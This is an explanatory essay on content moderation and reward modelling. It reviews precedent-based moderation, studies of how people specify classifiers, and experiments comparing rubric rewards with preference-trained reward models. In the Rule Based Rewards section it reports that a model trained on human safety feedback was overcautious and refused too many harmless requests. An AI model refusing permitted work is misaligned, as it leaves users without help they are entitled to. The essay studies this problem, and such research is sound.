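A common objection to deciding by precedent is that someone has to judge which cases are similar, and this seems to require the rule that precedents were supposed to replace. The remark about Dana's front door resembles "I love your garden, Dana" because both compliment her home, but it also resembles "I know which bus you take" because both show that the writer knows her movements. Deciding which resemblance matters requires some idea of what the rule is for.

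*Case Law Grounding* defines a precedent in a way that strengthens the objection. Chen and Zhang count a past case as a precedent if it supports a similar decision because of similar circumstances, and they add that such cases fall on the same side of the boundary as the new one. A moderator who applied this definition literally would need to know the answer before choosing the precedents.

Chen and Zhang reply that comparing two cases is more objective than judging one against a vague standard. Moderators may disagree about whether a remark "implies" serious harm but agree that it resembles another remark from a stranger who had been watching Dana's house. The list of chosen precedents also makes disagreements easier to examine, because it shows which comparison two moderators disagreed on.

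The results for binding precedents support this reply. If participants had made up their minds first and then chosen cases to match, decisions derived from the precedents would have been about as accurate as their own verdicts. They were more accurate, so the comparisons must have added something. Comparisons can still be wrong. In the Bluesky experiments, software found similar cases and nobody checked whether they applied, which led to false alarms.

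### Retrieving guidance drawn from past cases

One way to reduce the dependence on similarity is to write down what each past case teaches. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems*, tested this in a working moderation system that processes about 12 billion tokens a day. From roughly 300,000 labelled texts, they extracted more than 105,000 short pieces of guidance. Each contains a condition for using it, a mistake that models commonly make, the correct decision, and sometimes an example. An invented one for the discussion site might read:

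> If a post mentions where someone lives, check whether the writer has been quarrelling with that person. If so, treat the post as a threat, even if it contains no violent words.

For each new text, the system retrieves the ten most relevant pieces and adds them to the prompt, which always includes the list of categories. That list has three levels, with 94 categories at the most detailed one. The test used 1,500 texts and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. An answer counted as correct only if the model gave the exact category.

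| Guidance in the prompt | Exact category correct | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.4% |
| Pieces chosen at random | 57.0% | 4.4% |
| One short summary for all texts | 69.4% | 5.2% |
| Ten retrieved pieces | 82.1% | 7.1% |

Retrieved guidance also raised accuracy for three other models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, which improved from 67.6% to 90.4%. Qwen3-8B was more accurate with ten retrieved pieces of guidance than with one (65.8%) or thirty (79.2%).

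Most of the gain was in choosing between categories of harm. On the simpler question of whether a text was harmful at all, the average of Qwen3-8B's accuracy on harmful and harmless texts rose only from 94.7% to 95.9%. Retrieval also caused the most false alarms, and Sun and Zhang found that some retrieved rules led the model to flag harmless texts.

The distinctions between categories were fine, but people rarely disputed the labels, since annotation consistency checks exceeded 95%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that retrieved guidance helps a model learn distinctions a company's staff have already settled. It is much weaker evidence about posts like Dana's reply to Sam, where the staff might disagree about what the guidance should say.

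## Can people put into words what they want a classifier to catch?

People can usually say in general terms what they want a classifier to catch, but they tend to leave out exceptions and unusual cases until they see them. This happens even when a classifier only has to satisfy one person, so it is separate from disagreement between annotators. Several methods use real cases to draw out the missing details, and small studies of these methods have had mostly encouraging results.

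### Passing on a concept in words

Psychologists have studied how well people can describe a clearly defined category to each other. In *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet*, Chopra, Tessler and Goodman (2019) recruited 224 people online and paired them as teachers and students. Each teacher clicked on 50 pictures of invented creatures to find out which belonged to a made-up species, defined by a hidden rule such as having purple petals or thorns. The teacher then explained the species to the student in a chat room, and both took the same test on 50 new creatures.

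Students saw none of the labelled creatures, but were on average only 5.3 percentage points less accurate than teachers. Learning from the conversation also took 57 seconds less per concept than learning from the pictures, though having to click on all 50 creatures probably slowed the teachers down.

About half of the relevant messages were general statements, such as "they have saber teeth" or "all morseth[s] have long whiskers". Chopra and colleagues think this explains why language worked so well. A general statement gives the student the rule directly, whereas a student who learns from examples has to infer it.

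Students also picked up their teachers' mistakes. On average, a student's answers differed from their own teacher's on 11.1 of the 50 test creatures, compared with 13.5 for other teachers of the same concept. A written policy can pass on its author's misunderstandings in the same way. Some teachers also failed to find the obvious word, such as one who described wingless bugs as "like a worm".

### When words teach better than demonstrations

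Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell?*, used a game to test when language teaches better than demonstration. A learner moved around a screen collecting shapes, some of which added a point while others subtracted one. The shapes varied in colour, outline and fill, giving eight kinds. Only the teacher could see their values during play. After each round, the teacher either sent the learner a message or replayed the round while the learner watched. After ten rounds, the learner stated the value of each kind of shape.

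The rules varied in complexity, which is roughly the number of features a rule's shortest statement has to mention. "Blue shapes are good" has a complexity of 1, while "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes are good" has a complexity of 4. The table shows how much language improved the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). The values follow from the regression that Sumers and colleagues fitted to the results of 208 pairs.

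| Complexity of the rule | Odds with language, relative to demonstration |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 times as high |
| 4 | 2.3 times as high |
| 6 | 3.6 times as high |

For instance, if learners who watched demonstrations got 60% of their answers right, odds 3.6 times as high would mean about 84% correct. Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to settle on a rule simpler than the true one, though the evidence for this was weaker.

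In a second experiment with 284 pairs, the researchers hid the colour, outline and fill from some teachers. These teachers could still see where the valuable shapes were, but had to describe positions on the screen instead of writing "blue squares". Learners who read these descriptions did much worse, and even with the simplest rules they scored fewer points than learners who watched demonstrations. Hiding the features made little difference to teaching by demonstration. Sumers and colleagues conclude that language conveys complex concepts well because teacher and learner share words for the features that matter.

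The demonstrations probably conveyed less than a set of labelled examples would. Three-quarters of them got the highest possible score, so most teachers were just playing well, and few seem to have chosen shapes to show where the rule's boundary was.

Both experiments also used rules with a correct answer and features with ordinary names, and content moderation often has neither. Someone who wants to remove the remark about Dana's front door may have no word for what makes it menacing, and may not have decided whether to remove similar remarks too.

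### Building a comment filter in 15 minutes

*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could specify a filter for their own use. The 37 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no programming experience. They imagined running a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control had gone viral. Each labelled 100 real comments "keep" or "remove" to create a personal test set. On average, they wanted to remove 35.

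Each participant then built three filters, in random order, with 15 minutes for each:

- **Labelling.** The participant marks more comments as "keep" or "remove", and a simple statistical classifier learns from the labels. The system selects the comments that the classifier is least sure about.
- **Rules.** The participant lists words and phrases, and the filter removes comments that contain them. A rule can require a phrase from each of two lists, and can include exceptions.
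- **Prompting.** The participant describes the unwanted comments in ordinary language, with examples if they wish, and GPT-4 applies the description.

The table shows the differences between the finished filters in percentage points, with an asterisk for those that were statistically significant.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting minus labelling | −0.3 | +7.4 | +20.5* | +14.1* |
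| Prompting minus rules | +0.1 | −2.3 | +23.2* | +10.5* |
| Rules minus labelling | −0.4 | +9.7* | −2.7 | +3.6 |

Prompting had the highest F1, mainly because of its recall, which was 20.5 points higher than labelling's. This means it caught about seven more of the 35 unwanted comments. Since accuracy was almost the same, the prompts must also have removed about seven more comments that participants wanted to keep. Whether that is an improvement depends on which mistake the user minds more. One participant preferred a filter that removed too much, because other posts would fill the gap, while another worried about ending up in an echo chamber.

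Prompting was also the fastest method, but it soon stopped improving. On average, participants' prompts reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes and 95% of their best recall within seven. The keyword rules kept improving, and the gap in F1 between them and the prompts shrank from 15.5 points after five minutes to 10.5 at the end.

Precision barely improved with either prompts or rules. Participants mostly added new kinds of comment to remove, because they found it harder to narrow the descriptions they already had. One struggled to make GPT-4 distinguish threats from comments that merely used the word "shoot" or "kill", a distinction that also matters for the complaint about the exam. Another pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt, and GPT-4 still let it through.

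Which method felt easiest depended on how clear the participants' preferences were. They found labelling easiest when they could recognise what they disliked on sight but couldn't define it. Prompting suited clear, general preferences, such as a dislike of hate speech, and rules suited particular subjects, such as a recent bombing. Participants rated labelling less frustrating and mentally demanding than the other two methods, but they had no clear overall favourite.

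Labelling also frustrated some participants. One wanted to remove calls for violence but couldn't find any to label. Another wondered whether the classifier might learn to remove every comment that mentioned Texas if the unwanted ones happened to mention it.

Many participants who got stuck on a prompt started to mix the methods by pasting in misclassified comments as examples or writing keyword lists such as "Remove texts that refer to people as stupid, dumb, idiots".

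The models in this study are now old. The prompts ran on a November 2023 version of GPT-4, which classified comments in batches of ten to keep waiting times short. The labelling system used naive Bayes, a much simpler method than fine-tuning a language model. A current model would probably apply the same prompts more accurately, and a better classifier might learn more from the roughly 130 comments participants reviewed. The gaps between the methods could therefore differ today.

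Even a much better model would have to guess at preferences a participant never stated, so some of the plateau would probably remain. The participants had also all labelled 100 comments before they wrote anything, which is an advantage many policy writers lack.

### Criteria that change during grading

Seeing cases can change what people want as well as how they describe it. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this when nine software practitioners used a tool called EvalGen to write checks for a language model's output. EvalGen suggests criteria, turns them into automatic checks and compares the results with the user's own "good" and "bad" grades. The outputs were mostly lists of well-known people and things extracted from tweets.

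The practitioners needed criteria before they could grade, but grading changed their criteria. They redefined some, added others and went back to alter earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". Two practitioners graded some outputs before choosing any criteria, and one of them said this had revealed rules missing from the model's instructions. Another, who had chosen criteria first, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. But people who graded first still refined their criteria later.

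Shankar and colleagues infer that nobody can fully determine the criteria before judging outputs. This is a strong conclusion to draw from nine people who spent up to 40 minutes each on a task that mostly wasn't their own. But it is plausible and fits Hart's view that rule-makers haven't decided what they want in situations they have never considered. A moderator might write a rule against threats of violence with the post about Dana's bus in mind, then read the remark about her front door and realise the rule should cover signs of stalking too.

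A rubric finalized before grading will omit whatever its author hadn't thought of. If the author revises it halfway through grading, the early and late grades will follow different standards, even if one person gave them all. A sensible procedure is to draft the rubric, grade a sample, revise the wording, regrade the sample and only then finalize the rubric. The author should then test it on new items, since a rubric revised to fit one sample will fit that sample well.

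Drift isn't always an improvement. Some criteria in the study seemed to depend on which outputs people had seen, so two people who graded different samples might end up with different rubrics. Freezing the rubric at some point at least holds every later item to the same standard.

Sensible criteria can also lead to checks that miss most failures. In a separate test, Shankar and colleagues chose their own criteria for two tasks and compared EvalGen with a fully automatic tool. On product descriptions, EvalGen's checks caught 73% of the 49 bad outputs, while the automatic tool's caught 49%. Both tools wrongly rejected 39% of the good outputs. On information extracted from medical conversations, both caught only a third of the 27 bad outputs.

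### Interviewing people about cases

If people remember their criteria when they see cases, a language model can show them cases and ask questions. Bohra, Verkes and colleagues (2023), in *BYOC*, used this idea to help people write descriptions. (The name stands for "Build Your Own Classifier".) The method works as follows:

1. The user states the classifier's purpose and can write a short description of each class.
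2. A language model reads an example and asks the user questions about it, such as whether all appointments are important or only medical ones.
3. The model predicts the example's class and gives its reasons, and the user corrects any mistakes.
4. The model revises the class descriptions and moves on to the next example.

Only the finished descriptions go into the classifier's prompt. In the main experiment, 30 people built classifiers to sort their own email into "important" and "unimportant". Each person answered three questions about each of ten emails, and the researchers tested the resulting classifier on ten other emails. The table shows average accuracy with GPT-4 as the classifier.

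| What the prompt contained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own description | 66.7% |
| The same, with long emails summarised | 71.0% |
| The same, with labelled emails added | 74.7% |
| The same, with the user's explanations and answers also added | 76.7% |
| The co-authored description | 90.0% |

The users' own descriptions did little better than no description. Only 36% of the emails in the study were important, so a classifier that labeled every email unimportant would have been right about 64% of the time. Users said the questions reminded them of cases they had forgotten.

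The last two rows use the same interviews, but accuracy was 13.3 points higher when the model condensed the answers into a description than when the prompt included them in full. Bohra and colleagues suggest that condensing keeps the useful lessons from each email and discards irrelevant detail.

The order of the experiment may account for part of the gain. Participants labelled the test emails after the interview, and by then their idea of an important email could have changed. Only the co-authored descriptions could reflect that change, because participants had written their own descriptions at the start. The researchers could have measured this effect by asking participants to write a new description without help after the interview.

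Bohra and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model on 300 labelled emails from all the participants, and it reached 78.3%. This is a weak test of plain labelling, because people disagree about which emails are important and the model had to learn one standard for everyone.

A second experiment better shows how the method compares with plentiful labels. The task was to sort research paper abstracts into 11 topics, and the researchers answered the model's questions themselves.

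| Method | Labelled abstracts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple descriptions | none | 58.7% |
| Simple descriptions with examples | a few | 65.9% |
| Co-authored descriptions | 33 | 74.8% |
| The best fully trained classifier | 4,588 | 94.5% |

Interviews therefore worked better than a few examples but much worse than thousands of labels. GPT-3.5 wrote the interview descriptions in the table. When GPT-4 wrote them instead, accuracy fell to 63.2%, below the score for simple descriptions with examples. GPT-4's descriptions were longer and followed the training abstracts too closely, which suggests that a written description can overfit a few cases, as a trained classifier can.

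Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, studied interviews more generally under the name "generative active task elicitation". A language model asked people open-ended or yes-or-no questions, or invented borderline cases for them to judge. The tasks were content recommendation, moral judgments and rules for valid email addresses. People's answers often predicted their decisions better than prompts they had written unaided or examples they had labelled. Participants also said the interviews took less effort and raised considerations they hadn't thought of.

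### Revising a description after it makes mistakes

Interviews help with a first draft, but participants in the YouTube experiment had the most trouble improving their prompts afterwards. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) describes a tool for this stage. The tool runs its classifier five times on each comment and has users label the comments that get different results. It then groups the classifier's mistakes by likely cause. Users can pick a single mistake or a group, correct the tool's explanation of what went wrong, and choose among suggested changes to the prompt. Each change adds or edits only one criterion, so users can more easily see what the change is for.

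Sixteen students compared Promptimizer with an automatic method that rewrites a prompt using only the user's labels. Both methods started from the same prompt and had three rounds to improve it. All 16 preferred Promptimizer, and they found its changes easier to understand, although they found it fairly demanding.

The resulting filters were about equally good, with an F1 of 0.64 for Promptimizer and 0.63 for the automatic method. (The paper prints these figures as accuracy and gives Promptimizer's F1 as 0.756. The two columns are probably swapped, because F1 can't be higher than both precision and recall, which averaged 0.717 and 0.599.) The students' changes raised recall from 0.51 to 0.60 but left precision almost the same. Participants in the YouTube experiment had also improved recall more easily than precision.

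This test may understate the value of the students' guidance, for the opposite reason to the email experiment. The students labelled the test comments before they refined their filters, and at least one later changed his mind about some of his labels. A filter that followed his new view would have scored worse against his old labels.

The automatic method learned only from labels, so the study offers a limited comparison of user guidance with labelling. But it had no classifier trained directly on the labels and no group that revised prompts unaided, so it doesn't show whether Promptimizer is better than either. In a separate three-week trial, ten YouTube creators used Promptimizer to sort their own comments, and six kept using the tool or said they wanted to.

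Promptimizer's users mostly judged wording that a model had drafted, which may be easier than composing it. In *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances*, a system designed for experts who are short of time extracts candidate rules automatically and asks an expert to judge both the rules and individual examples. In tests on six datasets, as few as ten such questions produced higher F1 scores than existing methods of choosing examples to label did with 100. One rule can cover many texts, so a judgment about a rule can convey more than a single label. It may also take longer, because the expert has to imagine texts the rule would wrongly cover.

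## Do rubrics or preference comparisons make better reward models?

Rubrics tend to make better reward models when a request has several specific requirements that a judge can check. Models trained on preference comparisons often do as well or better at judging general quality, and they do much better on safety than rubrics drawn only from the user's request. A poor rubric can be worse than none, so results depend heavily on who or what writes the rubric. Few studies compare the two methods fairly, and many recent "rubric" models were also trained on preference pairs.

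### Calculating each reward

A preference-trained reward model gives each answer a single number, r. Its developers collect preference pairs and train the model to give the preferred answer the higher number. The usual formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance if the difference is 1 and a 95% chance if it is 3.

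A rubric reward starts from written criteria. A judge model decides whether an answer meets each one, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that it meets:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight.

Suppose a stranger messages Dana to say he knows which bus she takes, and she asks a chatbot what to do. Answer A is three plain sentences telling her to save the messages and report them to the site and the police. Answer B is a page of sympathetic advice with headings. It suggests travelling with a friend but never mentions saving or reporting the messages.

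| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to save the messages | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Tells her to report them | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Suggests a safer way to travel | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Doesn't blame her | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 8/10 = 0.8 | 4/10 = 0.4 |

A preference-trained model might give A a score of 1.1 and B a score of 1.9 because its annotators usually liked longer and warmer answers. The difference of 0.8 implies a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or 69%, that people prefer B. This disagrees with the rubric's reward, and most people would probably think the rubric was right.

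The rubric can also fail. Suppose answer C covers all four points and then tells Dana to publish the man's home address so that others can frighten him. It earns the full 1.0 because no criterion forbids this. Annotators comparing C with A would probably notice the problem and choose A. A preference-trained model can learn about qualities missing from the rubric, but it can also learn annotators' unwanted habits.

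Rubric scores also tie more often than learned scores, because the weights in the table allow only nine different totals, while a learned score can take almost any value.

Developers can use rubric-based and preference-based rewards in the same training methods. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If every answer gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt. In direct preference optimization (DPO), developers need the reward only to identify a better and a worse answer, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the other. A rubric used with DPO therefore produces preference pairs.

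### Checklists compared with trained reward models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, compared the two kinds of reward while keeping the rest of the training the same. Their checklists are rubrics made of yes-or-no questions, and the method has four steps:

1. Four small models answer each of 130,000 real requests, some well and some badly.
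2. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reads the answers and lists the ways an answer to that request could fail. It writes each as a question with a weight from 0 to 100.
3. The same large model scores two new answers on each question, averaging 25 attempts. Where a program can check a requirement, such as the use of a particular word, its verdict counts too.
4. The answer with the higher weighted average becomes the preferred one for DPO. Only the 40% of pairs with the widest gap on some question go into training.

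They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with these pairs. For comparison, they also picked the better answer using two highly rated reward models, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and ArmoRM (8 billion), and using the 72B model as a judge with no checklist. In the table, the first three benchmarks test whether a model follows specific instructions, and the last two measure how often a judge prefers its answers to those of a version of GPT-4. All figures are percentages.

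| What chose the better answer | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no further training) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 76.4 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| 72B judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| 72B judge with checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

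(The paper prints 76.0 for Skywork on IFEval, but the four scores behind that figure average 76.4.)

Checklists were the only method that improved results on all five benchmarks. They won on the three that test whether responses meet specific requirements, which the training also rewarded. But Skywork was slightly better on Arena-Hard and 8.6 points better on AlpacaEval, so the paper's title is too strong.

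The checklist questions themselves must have helped, not just the much larger model doing the scoring, because the same 72B model did worse on every benchmark when it judged without a checklist. Scoring all the answers with the checklists took about four days on eight Nvidia H100 processors. Using five attempts per question instead of 25 cut the time by 55% and kept much of the benefit.

Viswanathan and colleagues also found that a checklist improves when its writer has seen answers to the request. The trained model scored 75.3% on FollowBench when the 72B model saw answers before writing the checklist questions, and 72.8% when it wrote them from the request alone. People's criteria improve similarly when they look at cases.

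### Rubrics written from reference answers

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics as the reward in GRPO, on medical and science questions. OpenAI models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question from a reference answer. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. An essential criterion is that the answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents, the dose in the reference answer.

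This study had no preference-trained reward model, although it is often cited in favour of rubrics over preferences. Its main baselines were judges that rated each answer from 1 to 10. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark. In the rubric rows, the judge read the criteria and then gave one overall rating.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
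|---|---|
| Judge's rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with the reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from the reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer accounted for most of the improvement, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2 points. The rubric written without a reference answer was only 0.3 points ahead of the plain rating that used one, although the paper describes even its weakest rubric method as significantly better. HealthBench grades answers with physician-written rubrics, which probably favours a model trained on rubrics. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test without this bias, the best rubric method beat the plain rating by up to 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

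The content of the criteria mattered more than their weights. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional did not lower the score (38.8% without them and 37.2% with them), but keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Using one generic rubric for every question, with criteria such as "response is concise", also did worse than writing a rubric for each question.

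### Telling excellent answers from very good ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, did compare rubrics with preference-trained models, and they also explained mathematically which mistakes in a reward do the most damage. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving too far from the original model. The best solution then gives each answer this probability:

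new probability ∝ original probability × e^(reward / β)

Because the reward is in an exponent, the highest-scoring answers soon dominate. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.2, the top tenth of answers grows from 10% of the model's output to about 40%, while the bottom tenth shrinks to about 0.4%. Ranking bad answers in the wrong order therefore does little harm. But if the reward reversed the order of the best half, strong training would push the model towards answers of only median quality.

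Simple rubrics are weak at separating good answers from each other, because good answers often meet the same criteria. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote two answers about a girl with symptoms of a blood clot behind the eyes. Both gave the right diagnosis and scored 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 then compared the answers and revised the rubric. The new version gave credit for saying that the patient needed an urgent scan, which only one answer did, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27. The full method repeats this step several times, each time with the two answers that score highest under the current rubric.

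Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested the method by training Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO. The preference-trained reward models learned from GPT-4.1's choices between pairs of answers. The table shows win rates against the stronger Qwen3-8B on medical questions.

| Reward | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model, pairs written by Qwen3-8B-Base | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Preference model, pairs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
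| Preference model, both sets of pairs | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubric refined with one pair of Gemini 2.5 Pro answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubric refined with four varied pairs from strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

A rubric written from the prompt alone did worse than the preference model trained on Qwen3-8B-Base's own answers. After four rounds of refinement, the rubric did better than all three preference models. The Gemini answers that improved a rubric made a poor training set for a preference model. This is probably because a rubric keeps only the listed differences between answers, while a preference model can also learn features of Gemini's style unrelated to quality.

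GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, labelled the preference pairs and judged the win rates. This held the standard constant, but the win rates therefore reflect only GPT-4.1's judgments. The HealthBench scores, which are based on physicians' criteria, favour the same method, so the result is probably real. But the preference models may have needed more data. They learned from 5,000 pairs of each kind, while developers elsewhere have trained on as many as 20 million samples. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that specialised fields rarely have so much data.

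On pairs of high-quality answers, the refined rubrics matched GPT-4.1's preference only 47.9% of the time, compared with 40.3% for the original rubrics. Ties counted as errors, so some of the improvement may have come from producing fewer ties.

### Rules for safe answers

OpenAI tested written rules as a safety reward before most of this work. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, started from a policy that says which requests a chatbot should refuse and how. They broke it into short statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" and "contains judgmental language". A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the total reward is:

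total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Most φ terms are one of these probabilities or a combination of several. The helpfulness score comes from an ordinary preference-trained reward model, so the method uses rules in addition to preferences. The researchers fitted the weights on synthetic answers they had ranked according to the policy, for example by placing a polite refusal above a judgmental one. They needed only 518 hand-labelled answers, which they used to improve the grader's prompts.

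| Training | F1, combining safety and usefulness |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness preferences only | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness preferences and human safety feedback | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness preferences and written rules | 97.1 |

The rules scored 5.4 points higher than human safety feedback, but much of that gap reflects a weak baseline. Even the model with no safety feedback scored higher than the one trained on human feedback, which was overcautious and refused too many harmless requests. Mu and colleagues blame this partly on imprecise instructions to annotators. For instance, some annotators preferred answers about self-harm that gave an American hotline number, which is no use to people elsewhere. Annotators with clearer instructions might have done better, so the experiment partly compares a detailed description with a vague one.

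The method also needs a capable grader. The largest model tested judged the statements correctly 93.6% of the time, but the smallest was correct only 43.8% of the time.

Rubrics drawn from the user's request are much less suitable for judging safety. On the safety part of RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, the checklists of Viswanathan and colleagues picked the better answer 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork. They warn that their method is no substitute for safety training. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 59.3% on the same test for Rubric-ARM, a model that learns to write and apply rubrics from preference pairs, and 90.5% for ArmoRM.

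One plausible explanation is that a checklist based on the user's request penalizes refusals. If someone asks how to track another person's phone, the checklist will consist of steps for tracking a phone, and a refusal will fail every item. OpenAI's rules avoid this problem because they come from a safety policy.

### How much the quality of a rubric matters

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how far model-written rubrics fall short of human-written ones. The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers, chosen to be difficult. In many pairs, the worse answer is at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. Experts wrote a rubric for each request, usually with four to six yes-or-no criteria, without seeing the answers.

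Three reward models that give a single score were right on 47% to 50% of the pairs, no better than guessing. Judges that first wrote their own rubrics reached about 58%. Giving judges the experts' rubrics closed a reported "27% accuracy gap", presumably 27 percentage points. More computation during judging kept improving results with human rubrics but had diminishing returns with model-written ones.

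Models mostly missed requirements that were implicit in the request. For example, a walking tour for elderly visitors needs places to rest, and an explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents should avoid jargon. Human experts included such criteria, while models tended to restate the explicit instructions.

The low scores of the single-score models partly reflect how Zhang, Zhou and colleagues selected the pairs. ArmoRM scored 50.3% on RubricBench, but 90.4% on RewardBench in the tests by Chen and colleagues. RubricBench is good evidence that length and formatting can mislead reward models, but it can't show how often this happens with ordinary answers. The selection of pairs has less effect on the gap between human and model rubrics, because both kinds of rubric were tested on the same pairs.

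A bad rubric can make a model's judgments worse. In *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026), two models judged 300 difficult pairs using rubrics of different quality that the same models had written.

| Rubric | Tulu 3 8B, accuracy | Qwen3-8B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Picked at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| High quality | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Low quality | 39.6% | 49.3% |

GPT-5 rated the quality of the rubrics partly by how well they separated the preferred answer from the rejected one, so some of the effect is built into the ratings. But the results show that the judges followed the rubrics, including bad ones that led them away from answers they would otherwise have chosen.

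Kawabata and Sugawara responded by training a judge to reject bad rubrics. For each preference pair, a model writes 16 rubrics, which are labeled by their effect on the judge's margin, the log-probability of the correct choice minus that of the incorrect one. A rubric counts as helpful if the margin is positive and larger with it than without it, and as misleading if the margin is negative and smaller. One model then learns to write helpful rubrics, while the judge learns to assess whether a rubric is helpful and to decide without it if not.

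This training raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on four benchmarks to 78.5%, from 74.7% for a reasoning judge trained on the same preference pairs. With self-written rubrics but without the new training, that judge reached only 75.6%. A chatbot trained with DPO on the new judge's choices also improved, winning 40.9% of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval instead of 38.2%.

### Rubric models that learn from preference pairs

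The C2 judge writes and reads rubrics, but it learned what makes a good rubric entirely from preference pairs. Several other rubric models also depend on preference pairs. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained its reward model, Rubric-RM, on rubrics that another model wrote after comparing preferred and rejected answers, and kept only those consistent with the recorded preference.

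| System | Source of the criteria | Use of preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Checklists | The request and sampled answers | None in scoring, but the scores create new pairs for DPO |
| Rubrics as Rewards | Reference answers | None |
| Chasing the Tail | The request and strong answers | None in the rubric reward |
| Rule-Based Rewards | A safety policy | Rankings set the weights, and the total includes a preference-trained score |
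| Rubric-RM | Preferred and rejected answers | They supply the criteria and filter the rubrics |
| C2 | The request and both answers | They determine which rubrics count as helpful |
| ReVeR | The request alone | They filter the training data and later reward the rubric writer |
| RIGHTDIFF | Differences between two answers | They filter the training data and reward correct verdicts |

If one of the last four systems outperformed an ordinary preference-trained model, that would mean written criteria are a good intermediate step when learning from preferences. It would provide little evidence about whether a team could do without preference data.

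*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) introduces ReVeR, which uses one model with 4 billion parameters to write a rubric and another of the same size, the judge, to apply it. The rubric contains hard rules, which an answer either meets or breaks, and principles, on which the judge scores the answer from 0 to 100. The judge can also run short programs, for example to count words.

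Across eleven tests, Liu and Wang report average accuracies of 69.1% for ReVeR, 66.3% for Rubric-ARM and 65.8% for RRM, the best of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. These models also learn from preferences, but they write free-form arguments instead of applying a fixed rubric. The comparison changes if we average the published scores separately for the four instruction-following tests and the other seven.

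| Model | Parameters | Instruction following | Other tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReVeR | 4 billion | 69.1% | 69.2% | 69.1% |
| Rubric-ARM | 8 billion | 57.3% | 71.5% | 66.3% |
| RRM | 32 billion | 50.4% | 74.7% | 65.8% |

ReVeR's lead comes entirely from instruction following, so a different mix of tests would have produced a different winner. It finishes last of the three on the other tests, and 32B reasoning models lead on RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Its overall result is still good for such a small model.

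Some of ReVeR's advantage comes from running programs to check answers. In one example, the user wants a college recommendation containing the letter p at least 15 times. One answer had 16 p's and the other had 13. ReVeR and Rubric-ARM wrote almost the same rule, and both versions were fine, but their judges checked it differently. ReVeR's judge counted the p's with a program and chose correctly in all six runs, while Rubric-ARM's judge read the two answers and chose wrongly every time.

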